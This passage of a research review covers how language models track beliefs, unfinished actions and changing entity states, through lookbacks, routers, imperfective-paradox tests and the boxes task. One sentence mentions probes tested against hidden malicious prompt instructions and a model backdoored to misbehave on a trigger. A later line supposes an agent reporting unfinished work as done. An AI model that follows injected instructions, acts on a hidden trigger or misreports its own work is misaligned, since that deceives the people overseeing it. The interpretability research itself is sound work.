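Probes can show that a belief is present in the activations, but not how the model finds it when a question comes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Llama 3 70B and checked it in two other models, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to go through these steps:

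1. It gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the jar and *beer* are first, and Carla, the cup and *coffee* are second.
2. Attention copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token *coffee*, where they act as an address. Next to the address is the ID of *coffee* itself, "second drink". The token *beer* gets the IDs of Bob and the jar in the same way.
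3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt, where they act as a pointer.
4. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses, finds the match at *coffee*, and brings back "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*.
5. In later layers, attention uses "second drink" as a new pointer, finds *coffee* again and brings back the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

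The evidence that the model takes these last two steps, rather than fetching the word directly, comes from patching. The researchers ran the model on a second story with different drinks and the opposite order, where the right answer was *tea*, the first drink. They then copied the activation of the last token from that run into the original one. From about layer 56 on, this changed the answer from *coffee* to *tea*, so the activation already held the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to *beer*, which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither question. At that stage the last token must have held something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

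If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model also forms a *visibility ID* that links the two characters. A third lookback uses this ID to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what Bob is aware of.

Prakash and colleagues ran each of these experiments on 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so the results explain only its successes. Each character in these stories acts on a different container, so Bob may not know what is in Carla's cup, but he has no reason to hold a false belief about it. They report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, an existing collection of stories for testing this kind of reasoning. But the mechanism would work just as well for a question about what Carla *did*. It explains how a model connects a drink with a person, but not how it separates a belief from a fact that contradicts it.

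### Separate records or one record with labels

A model could plausibly keep Maxi's belief apart from the chocolate's real location in two ways. It might build separate records, one for the world and one for each belief or story, and store them differently. Or it might store everything in the same way, with labels that mark which situation each item belongs to. Decoding the belief and the fact separately doesn't show which method the model uses, because it could work with either.

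In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found that models have something like a record of the situation a text describes. Their probes have two parts. One reads individual properties, such as "nurse" and "physicist", from tokens. The other identifies which person each property belongs to, using a part of the activation space where a name and its property have similar values. The probes recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist". The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and on Spanish translations.

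*Propositional probes* often recovered the right facts even when the model gave a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues showed this with malicious instructions hidden in the prompt, a model trained to misbehave on a trigger, and questions that invite gender stereotypes. In these cases the model had represented what the text said but didn't use it properly. However, a proposition like WorksAs(Greg, nurse) has no operator in front of it, so to handle "Laura thinks Greg is a nurse", the probes would need a third part that identifies whose situation the proposition belongs to.

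Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for that missing part with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They tested versions of Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. They left each model unchanged and trained a small subspace of its activations so that copying only that subspace from another run would change the answer in a chosen way.

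They first found a subspace that carries the colour. A subspace trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about the real cup, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. The model therefore seems to store believed and real colours in the same format, perhaps because it represents all colours alike. This is evidence against separate kinds of storage, but it doesn't prove that belief and fact share one store.

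The researchers found the difference between belief and fact at the end of the question. They copied a small part of the activation there from a different text, about a different object in a different colour. In every case, copying from a text about belief made the model give the colour Anna believed was correct, and copying from a text about reality made it give the real one. The model never gave the copied text's own colour, as it should have if the copied part carried a colour. Steele and colleagues call this component a *router*, because it selects which situation the answer comes from.

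Belief and reality have different routers, and using the wrong one had at most 28% of the effect of using the right one. Deleting a router during an ordinary run of OLMo 2 7B reduced accuracy from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The deletion test is important because a subspace trained to change an answer may do so through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

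Probes alone would have identified the wrong place in the model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe on the colour words perfectly classified each colour as coming from the belief or from reality, but the subspace that controlled the colour didn't carry that information.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, extended the work to paintings, dreams, films, the past, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. They used Qwen, Pythia and Falcon models of about three billion parameters each. They trained a subspace to select the alternative colour in one kind of situation, then measured its effect in the others on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect in the original kind. The effect averaged 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon, so a subspace trained on "if things were different, the cup would be green" also mostly works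 on "Alice believes the cup is green" and "yesterday the cup was green". Belief was no more distinct from the hypothetical than other kinds were from each other.

In one run with Qwen, a simple difference vector changed 58% of answers, the same share as a random direction, while a trained four-dimensional subspace changed all of them. A difference vector for planned and actual events could fail in the same way, so it would also need to be compared with random directions.

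The researchers tested stacked operators with sentences such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", and with others about a painting of a photograph or a painting inside a belief. The models stored the colour in the usual format but had a new router for each combination, and this router had almost no effect on questions about the simpler situation. "Might believe" was an exception. Given a text in which someone *might* believe the cup is blue but does believe it is red, the models put 40% to 96% of the probability on red even when asked about the possible belief.

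These results support one format with labels more than separate kinds of record. The lookbacks fit this too, since an ordering ID is a label that ties a drink to a person. The routers do involve some separation, as do the directions that Ying and colleagues found to be specific to one type of truth. But the router tests used short, formulaic sentences and models of at most 24 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini models correctly answered similar questions about eight objects at once, so larger models can do the task, but they may not do it the same way.

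A label also doesn't have to affect every use of the information. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. By intervening on one subspace, they could change the colour the model reported without changing who it said should get the object. Intervening on a second subspace changed who got the object in every case, but changed the reported colour in only 32%. The separation was less clean in Falcon, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all. If event status works the same way, a model could correctly say that a move was only planned and still draw conclusions as if it had happened.

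The word "record" may also suggest something more permanent than what these models have. When a text described two objects, Qwen's activations at a later mention of one object encoded that object's colours only slightly more clearly than the other's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model goes back to the original sentence each time a question requires it, and on that view the text itself is the record.

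## Intended, unfinished and interrupted actions

People usually carry out a plan in stages, from deciding and preparing to starting, continuing and finishing, and a text may describe any of these stages without mentioning the outcome. "The team was moving the database" implies that the move had started, but not that it was finished. The verb form alone doesn't show whether an action took place, because the same form implies this for some actions but not for others.

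### The imperfective paradox

If "the boy was running in the park" is true, then "the boy ran in the park" is true too. But "the carpenter was building a gazebo" can be true even if the carpenter never built one, since a storm or a lack of money may have ended the work. Linguists call this contrast the *imperfective paradox*. (An imperfective verb form presents an event as ongoing, as *was* plus *-ing* does in English.)

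The two sentences differ because only building has a natural endpoint. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (2022), a survey, describes *telic* verbs as having a built-in goal that, once reached, changes something and completes the event. Building a gazebo is telic because the job is done once the gazebo exists. Running is *atelic* because any minute of running is also running, so a boy who stops after one minute has still run. Whether an event is telic also depends on the rest of the sentence, since running in the park is atelic and running to the park is telic.

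"The carpenter was building a gazebo" can be true even if the carpenter never finished it. This looks paradoxical under a simple theory in which the sentence is true at a moment only if that moment falls within a longer period over which the carpenter builds a gazebo. Under that theory, carpenters would finish every gazebo they work on.

The linguist David Dowty proposed a solution in the 1970s that uses possible worlds. His *inertia worlds* are exactly like the actual world up to a given moment and then develop "in ways most compatible with the past course of events", as LibreTexts' *Interactions between situation type (Aktionsart) and grammatical aspect* quotes him. On his account, "the carpenter was building a gazebo" is true at time t if, in every inertia world for t, the carpenter builds a gazebo over some period that includes t. The actual world need not be an inertia world, so the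 sentence can be true even if a storm later wrecks the frame. In the running example, what the boy did before t already counts as running and also happened in the actual world, so he ran whatever happens next.

Dowty's account has trouble when the cause of the interruption is already on its way. If a storm is heading for the gazebo while the carpenter works, the most natural continuation is that the frame collapses, yet the carpenter is still building a gazebo. Some later theories therefore depend on how the construction work would continue without outside interference.

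The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* instead treats the paradox as a case of the *frame problem*, an old problem in artificial intelligence about how to work out what an action will change without listing everything that could get in the way. One answer is to reason by default, assuming that the carpenter finishes unless there is information to the contrary. A reader can then reasonably guess from "was building" that there is now a gazebo, but should give up that guess on reading about the storm.

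### From intention to result

The verb form is only one of the ways a text can place an action between plan and result.

| Sentence | What it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The carpenter intended to build a gazebo. | The carpenter had decided to build one and thought it possible. | Whether any work took place |
| The carpenter was going to build a gazebo. | There was a plan, and the building still lay ahead. | Whether the building ever began |
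| The carpenter tried to build a gazebo. | The carpenter did something towards it. | Whether the building began, and whether it succeeded |
| The carpenter started building a gazebo. | Some of the building took place. | Whether the carpenter continued |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The building was in progress at that time. | Whether the carpenter finished |
| The carpenter finished building a gazebo. | There was a gazebo. | Whether it is still there |

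Intending is different from wanting, since people often intend to exercise without wanting to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines an intention as a choice with commitment. Someone who intends to do something looks for a way to do it, avoids other plans that would get in the way, and checks whether the attempt is succeeding. "The team intended to move the database on Friday" is therefore some evidence that nobody planned to run a long report on the old server that night, but it doesn't imply that anyone copied any files.

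A later stage does not always imply the earlier ones. Someone can delete a database without intending or trying to. Someone can also try to do something without starting it, as when an engineer tries to move a database but can't log in. Starting an atelic action, which has no built-in endpoint, is enough to have done it, so a boy who started running has run, if only a few steps, whereas a carpenter who started building a gazebo has not yet built one.

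Several of these sentences also suggest more than they strictly imply. *Tried to* and *was going to*, like *planned to*, often hint at failure. (People also withdraw their plans later in a conversation, which is a separate problem.)

### Gazebos and running tracks

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, tested whether models distinguish telic verbs, such as "build", from atelic verbs, such as "run". They chose 100 verbs of each kind and used Gemini to help write two short texts per verb, one with an interruption and one without. People checked the resulting 400 examples. For each example, a model had to decide whether a conclusion in the simple past was true, false or unknown.

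The seven models tested were all open and had 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Yi 1.5, DeepSeek LLM, Gemma 2 and GLM-4. The basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician and use no common-sense assumptions.

| Text | Conclusion | Right answer | Accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown | 0–47% |
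| The same, but a storm wrecked the half-built frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False | 3–47% |
| The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | True | 97–100% |
| The same, but it started to hail. | The athletes ran on the track. | True | 85–98% |

When the text did not mention an outcome, six of the seven models answered that the carpenter had built the gazebo, or the equivalent, in 94% to 100% of cases, and Qwen did so in 53%. The six models' near-perfect results on running are therefore little evidence that they understood it, since they would get the same results by accepting the simple past for every verb.

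The results for the interrupted examples are more worrying. Even when a storm interrupted the carpenter's work, the models answered that he had built the gazebo in 46% to 75% of cases. Most of their other wrong answers were "unknown", a smaller mistake because the carpenter might have resumed work afterwards. Gemma was right only 3% of the time, but its errors were split about evenly between "true" and "unknown".

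Accuracy on interrupted actions also depended on the kind of verb. It averaged 46% for movement towards a goal, such as crossing something, 21% for changes of state, such as repairing something, and 18% for making something. The 46% is a rough figure because there were only eight movement verbs. Ma and Miyao suggest that the idea of an object coming into existence has an especially strong influence on what a model predicts.

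### Better instructions and bigger models

Ma and Miyao then tried three other prompts. In one, they explained the linguistic rule, with "was building" as an example. In another, they asked the model to reason first about whether the action had an endpoint and whether it was completed. In the last, they asked for three scenarios in which the action occurs but the result does not follow. The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from their figures.

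| Prompt | No outcome given: model answers "built" | Interrupted: model answers "built" | Interrupted: model correctly answers "not built" | Running: model correctly answers "ran" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 91% | 54% | 23% | 99% |
| Linguistic rule | 62% | 40% | 34% | 94% |
| Reasoning first | 33% | 26% | 24% | 60% |
| Three scenarios | 19% | 17% | 18% | 22% |

The more strongly a prompt discouraged the models from assuming completion, the less often they accepted that the athletes had run. With the last prompt, Llama and Gemma rejected this every time. On interrupted actions, the models mostly changed their answers from "true" to "unknown", so they made fewer bad errors but didn't give many more right answers. The exception was DeepSeek, which still assumed completion in every case without a stated outcome, both when given the rule and when asked for three scenarios.

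Ma and Miyao describe this as a failure to adjust caution to the type of verb. That is fair for the first of the three prompts, which explained how to treat each type, but the other two prompts partly caused the errors. One asks whether a run was "completed", which encourages the answer no. The other asks for three scenarios in which athletes are running on a track and yet have not run. No such scenarios exist, so a model that follows the instruction is led to the wrong answer.

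Size helped much more than prompting. Ma and Miyao gave the basic prompt to five versions of Qwen 2.5:

| Parameters | No outcome given: model answers "built" | Interrupted: model correctly answers "not built" | Running: model correctly answers "ran" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 53% | 20% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 61% | 24% | 98% |
| 32 billion | 9% | 53% | 92% |
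| 72 billion | 16% | 43% | 97% |

The two largest models usually recognised that "was building" leaves the outcome open, while still accepting that "was running" implies "ran". They still missed about half of the interrupted cases. Ma and Miyao don't report how many of those errors were "true" and how many "unknown", so the larger models may have mostly answered "unknown", which is the milder mistake. Performance didn't always improve with size, although Ma and Miyao call the improvement monotonic. The 14-billion model did worse than the 7-billion one on the examples with no outcome, and the 72-billion model did worse than the 32-billion one.

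### Whether the models represent the difference

Ma and Miyao conclude that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" but don't use it when they answer. They base this on the activations of BERT, an older and much smaller model that was not among the seven. The cosine similarity between BERT's activations for the two forms of a verb was slightly higher for movement verbs (about 0.78) than for verbs for making things (about 0.75). If models made errors because they confused the two forms, they should have made more errors on movement verbs, but they made fewer.

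This evidence is weak because it rests on a correlation across four classes of verbs and is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). We would also expect BERT's activations for "was building" and "built" to differ simply because the words are different, so a difference doesn't show that BERT represents one event as finished and the other as open. *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (Pruś, Steedman and Lopez, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which GPT-2's activations did not match what the imperfective paradox predicts.

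A better test would examine the activations of the models that gave the wrong answers. Researchers could train a probe on finished and unfinished actions in Llama or Qwen, check that it works on verbs not in its training data, and then patch the relevant part of the activations from "built" into "was building". If that changed the answer only for telic verbs, the model would have a representation of completion that affects its answers.

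### When guessing completion is reasonable

The basic prompt asked for strict logic, but most readers don't reason that strictly. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) asked 108 native English speakers the same kind of question: if "I was eating a strawberry" is true, does it *necessarily* mean that "I ate a strawberry" is also true? Participants answered on a slider from no to yes.

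In theory, the answer is no for every telic phrase, but people leaned clearly towards no on only 4 of the 30: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. They leaned towards yes on 14 and were divided on the other 12. One participant described weighing up how likely the person was to finish, and people are much more likely to finish eating a strawberry than writing a novel.

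So a model that assumes completion when a text gives no outcome often does what people do, and Ma and Miyao had no human answers to their examples for comparison. But this is only a partial defence of the models, because people distinguished between strawberries and novels, while most of the small models accepted nearly everything. DeepSeek accepted all 100 telic examples, which included inventing, composing and renovating.

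Guessing that an action had its usual outcome is much harder to defend once the text reports an interruption, because such a guess is useful only while the outcome is unknown. Pruś and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of interruptions by adding one to each phrase, such as a bird stealing the strawberry, and collecting about 50 judgments on each. Answers moved significantly towards "no" for almost all actions that happen in an instant, such as catching a ball, and for just under half of the 20 longer actions.

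For some of the remaining phrases, such as writing a novel, the answers could change little because most people had already said no. People were still divided on others. Some didn't think an action had to reach its endpoint, so they accepted "I read a book" from someone who never finished the last chapter and "I walked up a mountain" from someone whose sprained ankle kept them from the top. In another example, someone throws away a rotten orange while peeling it, and a reader could think the peeling was already finished.

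Human readers therefore don't always judge the simple past false when an action is interrupted. But this ambiguity doesn't explain the small models' errors very well. Walking up a mountain is movement towards a goal, the kind of action on which those models did best. They did worst on making things, where there is little ambiguity, since hardly anyone would call a wrecked frame a gazebo.

GPT-4, which is older but much more capable than those seven models, handled the interruptions well. Pruś and colleagues asked it each question 100 times at each of three randomness settings. It accepted "I ate a strawberry" 94% of the time without an interruption, and never when the bird interrupted. With an interruption, it answered yes less than 5% of the time for every telic phrase on which the researchers agreed, except reading a book. For that phrase, yes answers rose from 0% to 85% when the text mentioned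 the unfinished chapter. People were often split on questions where GPT-4 always gave the same answer.

### Actions inside a story

A longer text gives a model more clues about the outcome, but also more to keep track of. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 16 short stories from earlier experiments with people. Each story contained an action in one of two forms, such as "Lena ran down the stairs" or "Lena was running down the stairs". The models were GPT-4o and versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

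| Story | Statement | Expected answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena is downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena is not downstairs | False | 93% | 89% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena is downstairs | False | 61% | 35% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena is not downstairs | True | 71% | 18% |

Removing the story didn't solve the problem, and larger models had no clear advantage. The expected answers are too strict, though. "Lena was running down the stairs" places her on the stairs at that moment, but she may well have arrived by the end of the story, so "can't decide" would be a good answer, yet it counted as wrong. The models chose neither true nor false in only 9% of their answers, so excessive caution explains little of their low scores.

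The same models can ignore the verb form when judging whether an action is complete but use it when explaining what caused a noise. In one story, Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes, Alisha watered the plants, and later there was a loud noise. Asked what caused the noise, both people and models were more likely to name the dishes if Rob "was washing" them, since he might still have been at the sink. The effect was smaller in most models than in people, and larger models came closer to the human pattern.

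Language models may also use the verb form less as a story goes on. When de Langis and colleagues asked models to complete a word from a few letters, the models often chose a word from the action they had just read about, especially if the verb form showed the action as ongoing. By the end of the story, they chose that word about a third less often, and the verb form made less difference.

In *CoRE*, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025) studied which conditions in a story decide whether a character reaches a goal. In one story, a boy called Sam is too afraid of monsters to sleep until his father gives him a "magic" blanket. Sam's trust in his father decides the outcome, because without it he would probably still lie awake. The fact that he is a small child is relevant, but changing it would probably not change the outcome.

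Most of the six models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, could recognise whether a condition was relevant, with four scoring 86 or 87 out of 100. None scored above 59 on recognising whether a condition made the outcome more or less likely. The same weakness could produce the gazebo errors, if a model recognises that a storm is relevant to the building but not that it prevents the result. Supplying a condition that decides the outcome improved the models' judgments of outcomes by 2% to 6%.

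Vallurupalli and Ferraro also asked whether "Sam was sleeping well" means that "Sam slept well", first alone and then with the story. With the story, GPT-4o's score for "true" rose from 37 to 69 and its score for "false" rose from 50 to 64, while Llama 3.1 8B's score for "true" fell from 48 to 23. These scores are weak evidence about the imperfective paradox, because sleeping is atelic and the answer key depended on what happened in the story, which the models were not given in the first version. When the researchers asked only whether an outcome was true in the story, using "was sleeping" or "slept" made little difference to most models' scores and none to GPT-4o's.

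One of their set-ups comes close to a test of intentions. The models were given only a person's intended goal and one condition, and had to judge whether the person succeeded. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were among the models that more often answered "unsure" with so little information, which is usually the right response to an intention.

None of these studies compared "planned to", "intended to" and "was going to" with descriptions of later stages of the same action. No published test of the imperfective paradox seems to include the frontier models of 2026. Given GPT-4's results, those models would probably not conclude that the carpenter built the gazebo despite the storm. A harder test would use the long, untidy records that agents work from, where an interruption may be one line among hundreds and an agent may report its own unfinished work as done.

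## Keeping track of a described situation as it changes

If a log reports that the team moved the database, restored an older copy and then deleted the first server, a reader who wants to find the data has to combine all three events. Researchers call this *entity tracking*, which means following where things are and what state they are in as a text describes changes. Only actual events should change the tracked state, so how a model tracks entities also affects how it handles events that someone only planned or supposed.

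### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test that several later studies build on. A short version goes like this. The jar and the book are in Box 1, and the apple is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 1. Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the…

The answer is the book, the watch and the apple. The full task has seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and up to twelve operations. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and nothing else. The objects, such as a rock or a brain, have no usual place among numbered boxes, so a model can't guess the answer from general knowledge.

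Among the models that Kim and Schuster first compared, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed a box's contents from the objects mentioned with it. GPT-3.5 named the right contents more than a quarter of the time even after seven changes to the same box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated what the box had contained at the start. Kim and Schuster link the difference to training on computer code, where variables keep changing value, because the GPT-3.5 versions were trained on it and the weaker GPT-3 versions were not.

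### A running picture or a search at the end

A model could plausibly get the right answer in two ways. It could update a representation of the whole situation after each sentence, so that after "Remove the jar from Box 1" its activations would encode the current contents of every box. Or it could combine the relevant information only when it is asked about a particular box.

Early research seemed to support the running picture. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied two older models, BART and T5, with texts about pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids in seven beakers. Simple probes recovered the final contents of about 75% of the beakers. The researchers also took the activations from a text in which someone empties one beaker, and replaced those for the description of a second beaker with activations from a text in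 which someone empties that second beaker. Neither text left both beakers empty, yet the share of the model's instructions that made sense if both were empty rose from at most 20% to 58% in BART, and from at most 38% to 75% in T5.

Kim and Schuster later showed that the 75% came mostly from easy cases. In 63% of the cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In many of the others, the beaker ended up empty, which a model can tell from a single instruction to drain it. On the remaining 12%, where a model would have to combine the initial contents with later changes, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

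BART and T5 also process their input in both directions, so their activations for the initial description of a beaker can include information from later instructions. GPT and Llama models process text from left to right and can't revise the activations of earlier tokens. If they track the beaker's state as it changes, they have to compute the updated state at later tokens.

The best-known evidence that language models keep track of a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small GPT model trained only on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. Placing a disc flips every opposing disc caught in a line between it and another disc of the player's colour, so one move can change several squares without the list recording those changes. Probes could recover the state of the board from the model's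 activations, and its predictions of legal moves depended on that representation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same eight-layer network further. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board.

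But Othello-GPT's training strongly favors representing the whole board, because the next legal move could be anywhere and the model is tested after every move. A model reading about boxes may have to answer only one question about one box at the end, or none at all.

### Probing for the whole situation

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations in models trained on ordinary text and code. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B on a slightly reworded version of the boxes task. They examined the activation at the last word before the answer, which is *the* in "Box 1 contains the".

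One set of probes predicted which box each object was in, or that it was in none. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes stayed below 30% accuracy in Code Llama, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question asked about, and reached almost 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

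The 90% figure overstates how well the probes did, because most of the objects in a text aren't in any given box. The probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it. Still, the model clearly had more information about the queried box than about the others.

A model could also represent the whole situation until the question arrives and then drop what it doesn't need. Tang and colleagues checked for this by probing the full stop after the last operation, but the results were no better. They also tried to read a box's contents at the point where each operation names the box. In Code Llama, these probes detected only 29% of the objects in the box, and 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. For Llama, the figures were 51% and 15%.

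The models also didn't seem to work through the changes in order once they reached the question. If they had, a box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but the probes found no such sequence. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant objects in parallel at the end.

The probes may have missed information stored in another form, and Code Llama did poorly on the full task. With the prompt used in most experiments, it answered completely correctly in at most 23% of cases, partly because it had trouble answering that a box was empty. The researchers therefore based most of their experiments on examples where the model at least began its answer correctly. The way the models handle a removal is stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

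### The removal tag

A model that gathers objects at the end has to leave out the jar that someone removed when it answers a question about Box 1. Tang and colleagues compared each object's score as the next word with and without the sentence describing the removal. Adding that sentence raised most objects' scores, but it raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell behind the others. This also happened, to a lesser degree, when the object was removed from a box that the question didn't ask about.

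The researchers then trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as "never there", "there" or "removed". In Code Llama, the probes could detect "removed" at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence. Tang and colleagues call this signal a *remove tag*. Deleting it at the object's name, in an early layer, often brought the object back into the answer, while deleting it at the box number had no effect on the answer.

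So the model had information about which box the object had left, but it relied on a tag attached only to the object. After "Remove the jar from Box 1", it in effect leaves out *jar*, whichever box the question is about. The model handles putting an object into a box more precisely, through the kind of lookback that also finds characters' beliefs. To move an object, it combines the two, putting a removal tag on the object and linking it to its new box.

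The original boxes task couldn't reveal this shortcut because each object appears in only one place, so leaving it out everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from its box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail.

| Text | Object wrongly left out: 13B | Object wrongly left out: 70B | Restored by deleting the tag: 13B | Restored by deleting the tag: 70B |
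|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 3 holds the hat. Remove the hat **from Box 0**. Box 3 contains the… | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains the… | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 contains the… | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The last two columns cover only the texts where the model had made the error, and show the best result from deleting the tag in a single layer. For the larger model, the 50% in the bottom row is based on at most four texts.

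Some omissions in the top row aren't clear mistakes. A person told to remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it might assume the writer got the number wrong and take the hat out of Box 3. The two pills are a better test because the text makes clear which one to remove. The tag explains most of the errors in that case, since deleting it usually brought the second pill back.

Calling the tag global fits the 13-billion-parameter model much better than Llama, the 70-billion-parameter one. Llama almost always treated the peach as present again after someone put it in a new box, and it kept track of the second pill in 73% of cases, so it must have some way to limit or override the tag. Tang and colleagues also found signs of a mechanism specific to each box, but they consider it too weak to override the global one.

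Deleting the tag helped Code Llama much less with the peach than with the other objects. The order of the operations matters in that text, and erasing the removal doesn't give the model the information that the peach went into Box 0 afterwards.

### Models trained to report every state

Models that have to give the full situation after every change might produce different results. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to output the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Their main model had 160 million parameters.

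The obvious method is to take the last order, apply the next rearrangement and repeat. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that the models did this. Instead, the models seemed to combine neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For eight rearrangements, a₁ to a₈, the calculation is

((a₁a₂)(a₃a₄))((a₅a₆)(a₇a₈))

This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and 100 rearrangements take seven rounds. An intermediate result such as a₃a₄ represents the combined effect of the third and fourth rearrangements on whatever arrangement came before them, rather than an arrangement of the objects.

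Part of the evidence comes from patching. At deeper layers, the researchers could patch a longer opening stretch of the sequence without affecting the final answer, and the length of this stretch grew exponentially with depth, as expected from repeated pairing. Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then using a similar pairing process to find the correct order among those left. These models generally did worse on longer sequences.

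Unlike the models that Tang and colleagues studied, these small models have the whole situation available after every change, but they don't work it out by updating it step by step. Part of the difference must come from training, since the small models had to report the full order each time. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording also matters. "Remove the jar" names the object, so a model can find it later by searching the text. "Move the first item to fourth place" doesn't name an object, and its effect depends on the order at that moment.

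One version of the boxes task falls between the two. Kim and Schuster added the instruction "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which requires a model to work out what Box 1 contained at that point. GPT-3.5 could do this after a few changes, but its accuracy soon fell to about the baseline as more changes were made. Tang and colleagues used only operations that name their objects, so their conclusion may not apply to this version.

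### Reading a whole sequence of states

In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to decode every intermediate state in bAbI, a collection of simple artificial stories about people who carry objects between rooms. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although no sentence states its new location. Liu's decoder used the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to recover the objects' locations after each sentence with 98.1% accuracy. This result seems at first to contradict the idea of a search at the end.

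A control experiment showed that the decoder could track the football without any of the language model's processing. Liu replaced the activations with the model's input embeddings, the numbers that stand for the words of the current sentence before any layer has processed them, and accuracy was 98.5%. The decoder carried information from one sentence to the next and had a built-in rule that a held object goes wherever its holder goes. A simple linear probe that used one activation at a time got only 42% of the locations right, which is closer to what Tang and colleagues found.

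### More natural stories

The boxes task is more like a puzzle than ordinary reading, and it may make entity tracking look harder than it is. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short, readable stories about people moving objects and asked 48 people and a range of models where a particular object ended up.

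People answered 75% of the open questions and 79% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the open questions, their accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the hardest ones they read. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level of difficulty. On a test that compared the probabilities of right and wrong endings, the accuracy of Pythia models rose from 54% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion, and reached human level at 410 million. The models also did well when the objects had invented names, so they weren't relying on where such things are usually kept.

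This is good evidence that tracking an object doesn't require a huge model or one specialised in code. It is less useful for deciding whether a model keeps a running picture or searches the text, because Drożdż and Heilbron studied only the answers. The question was also about one named object, so a model could often answer by finding the last place where someone put it. A question about a box's contents would require checking every object that might be there. The people had 40 seconds to read each story before the question appeared, whereas a model can draw on the whole text when it answers, as a search requires.

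### The strongest models of 2026

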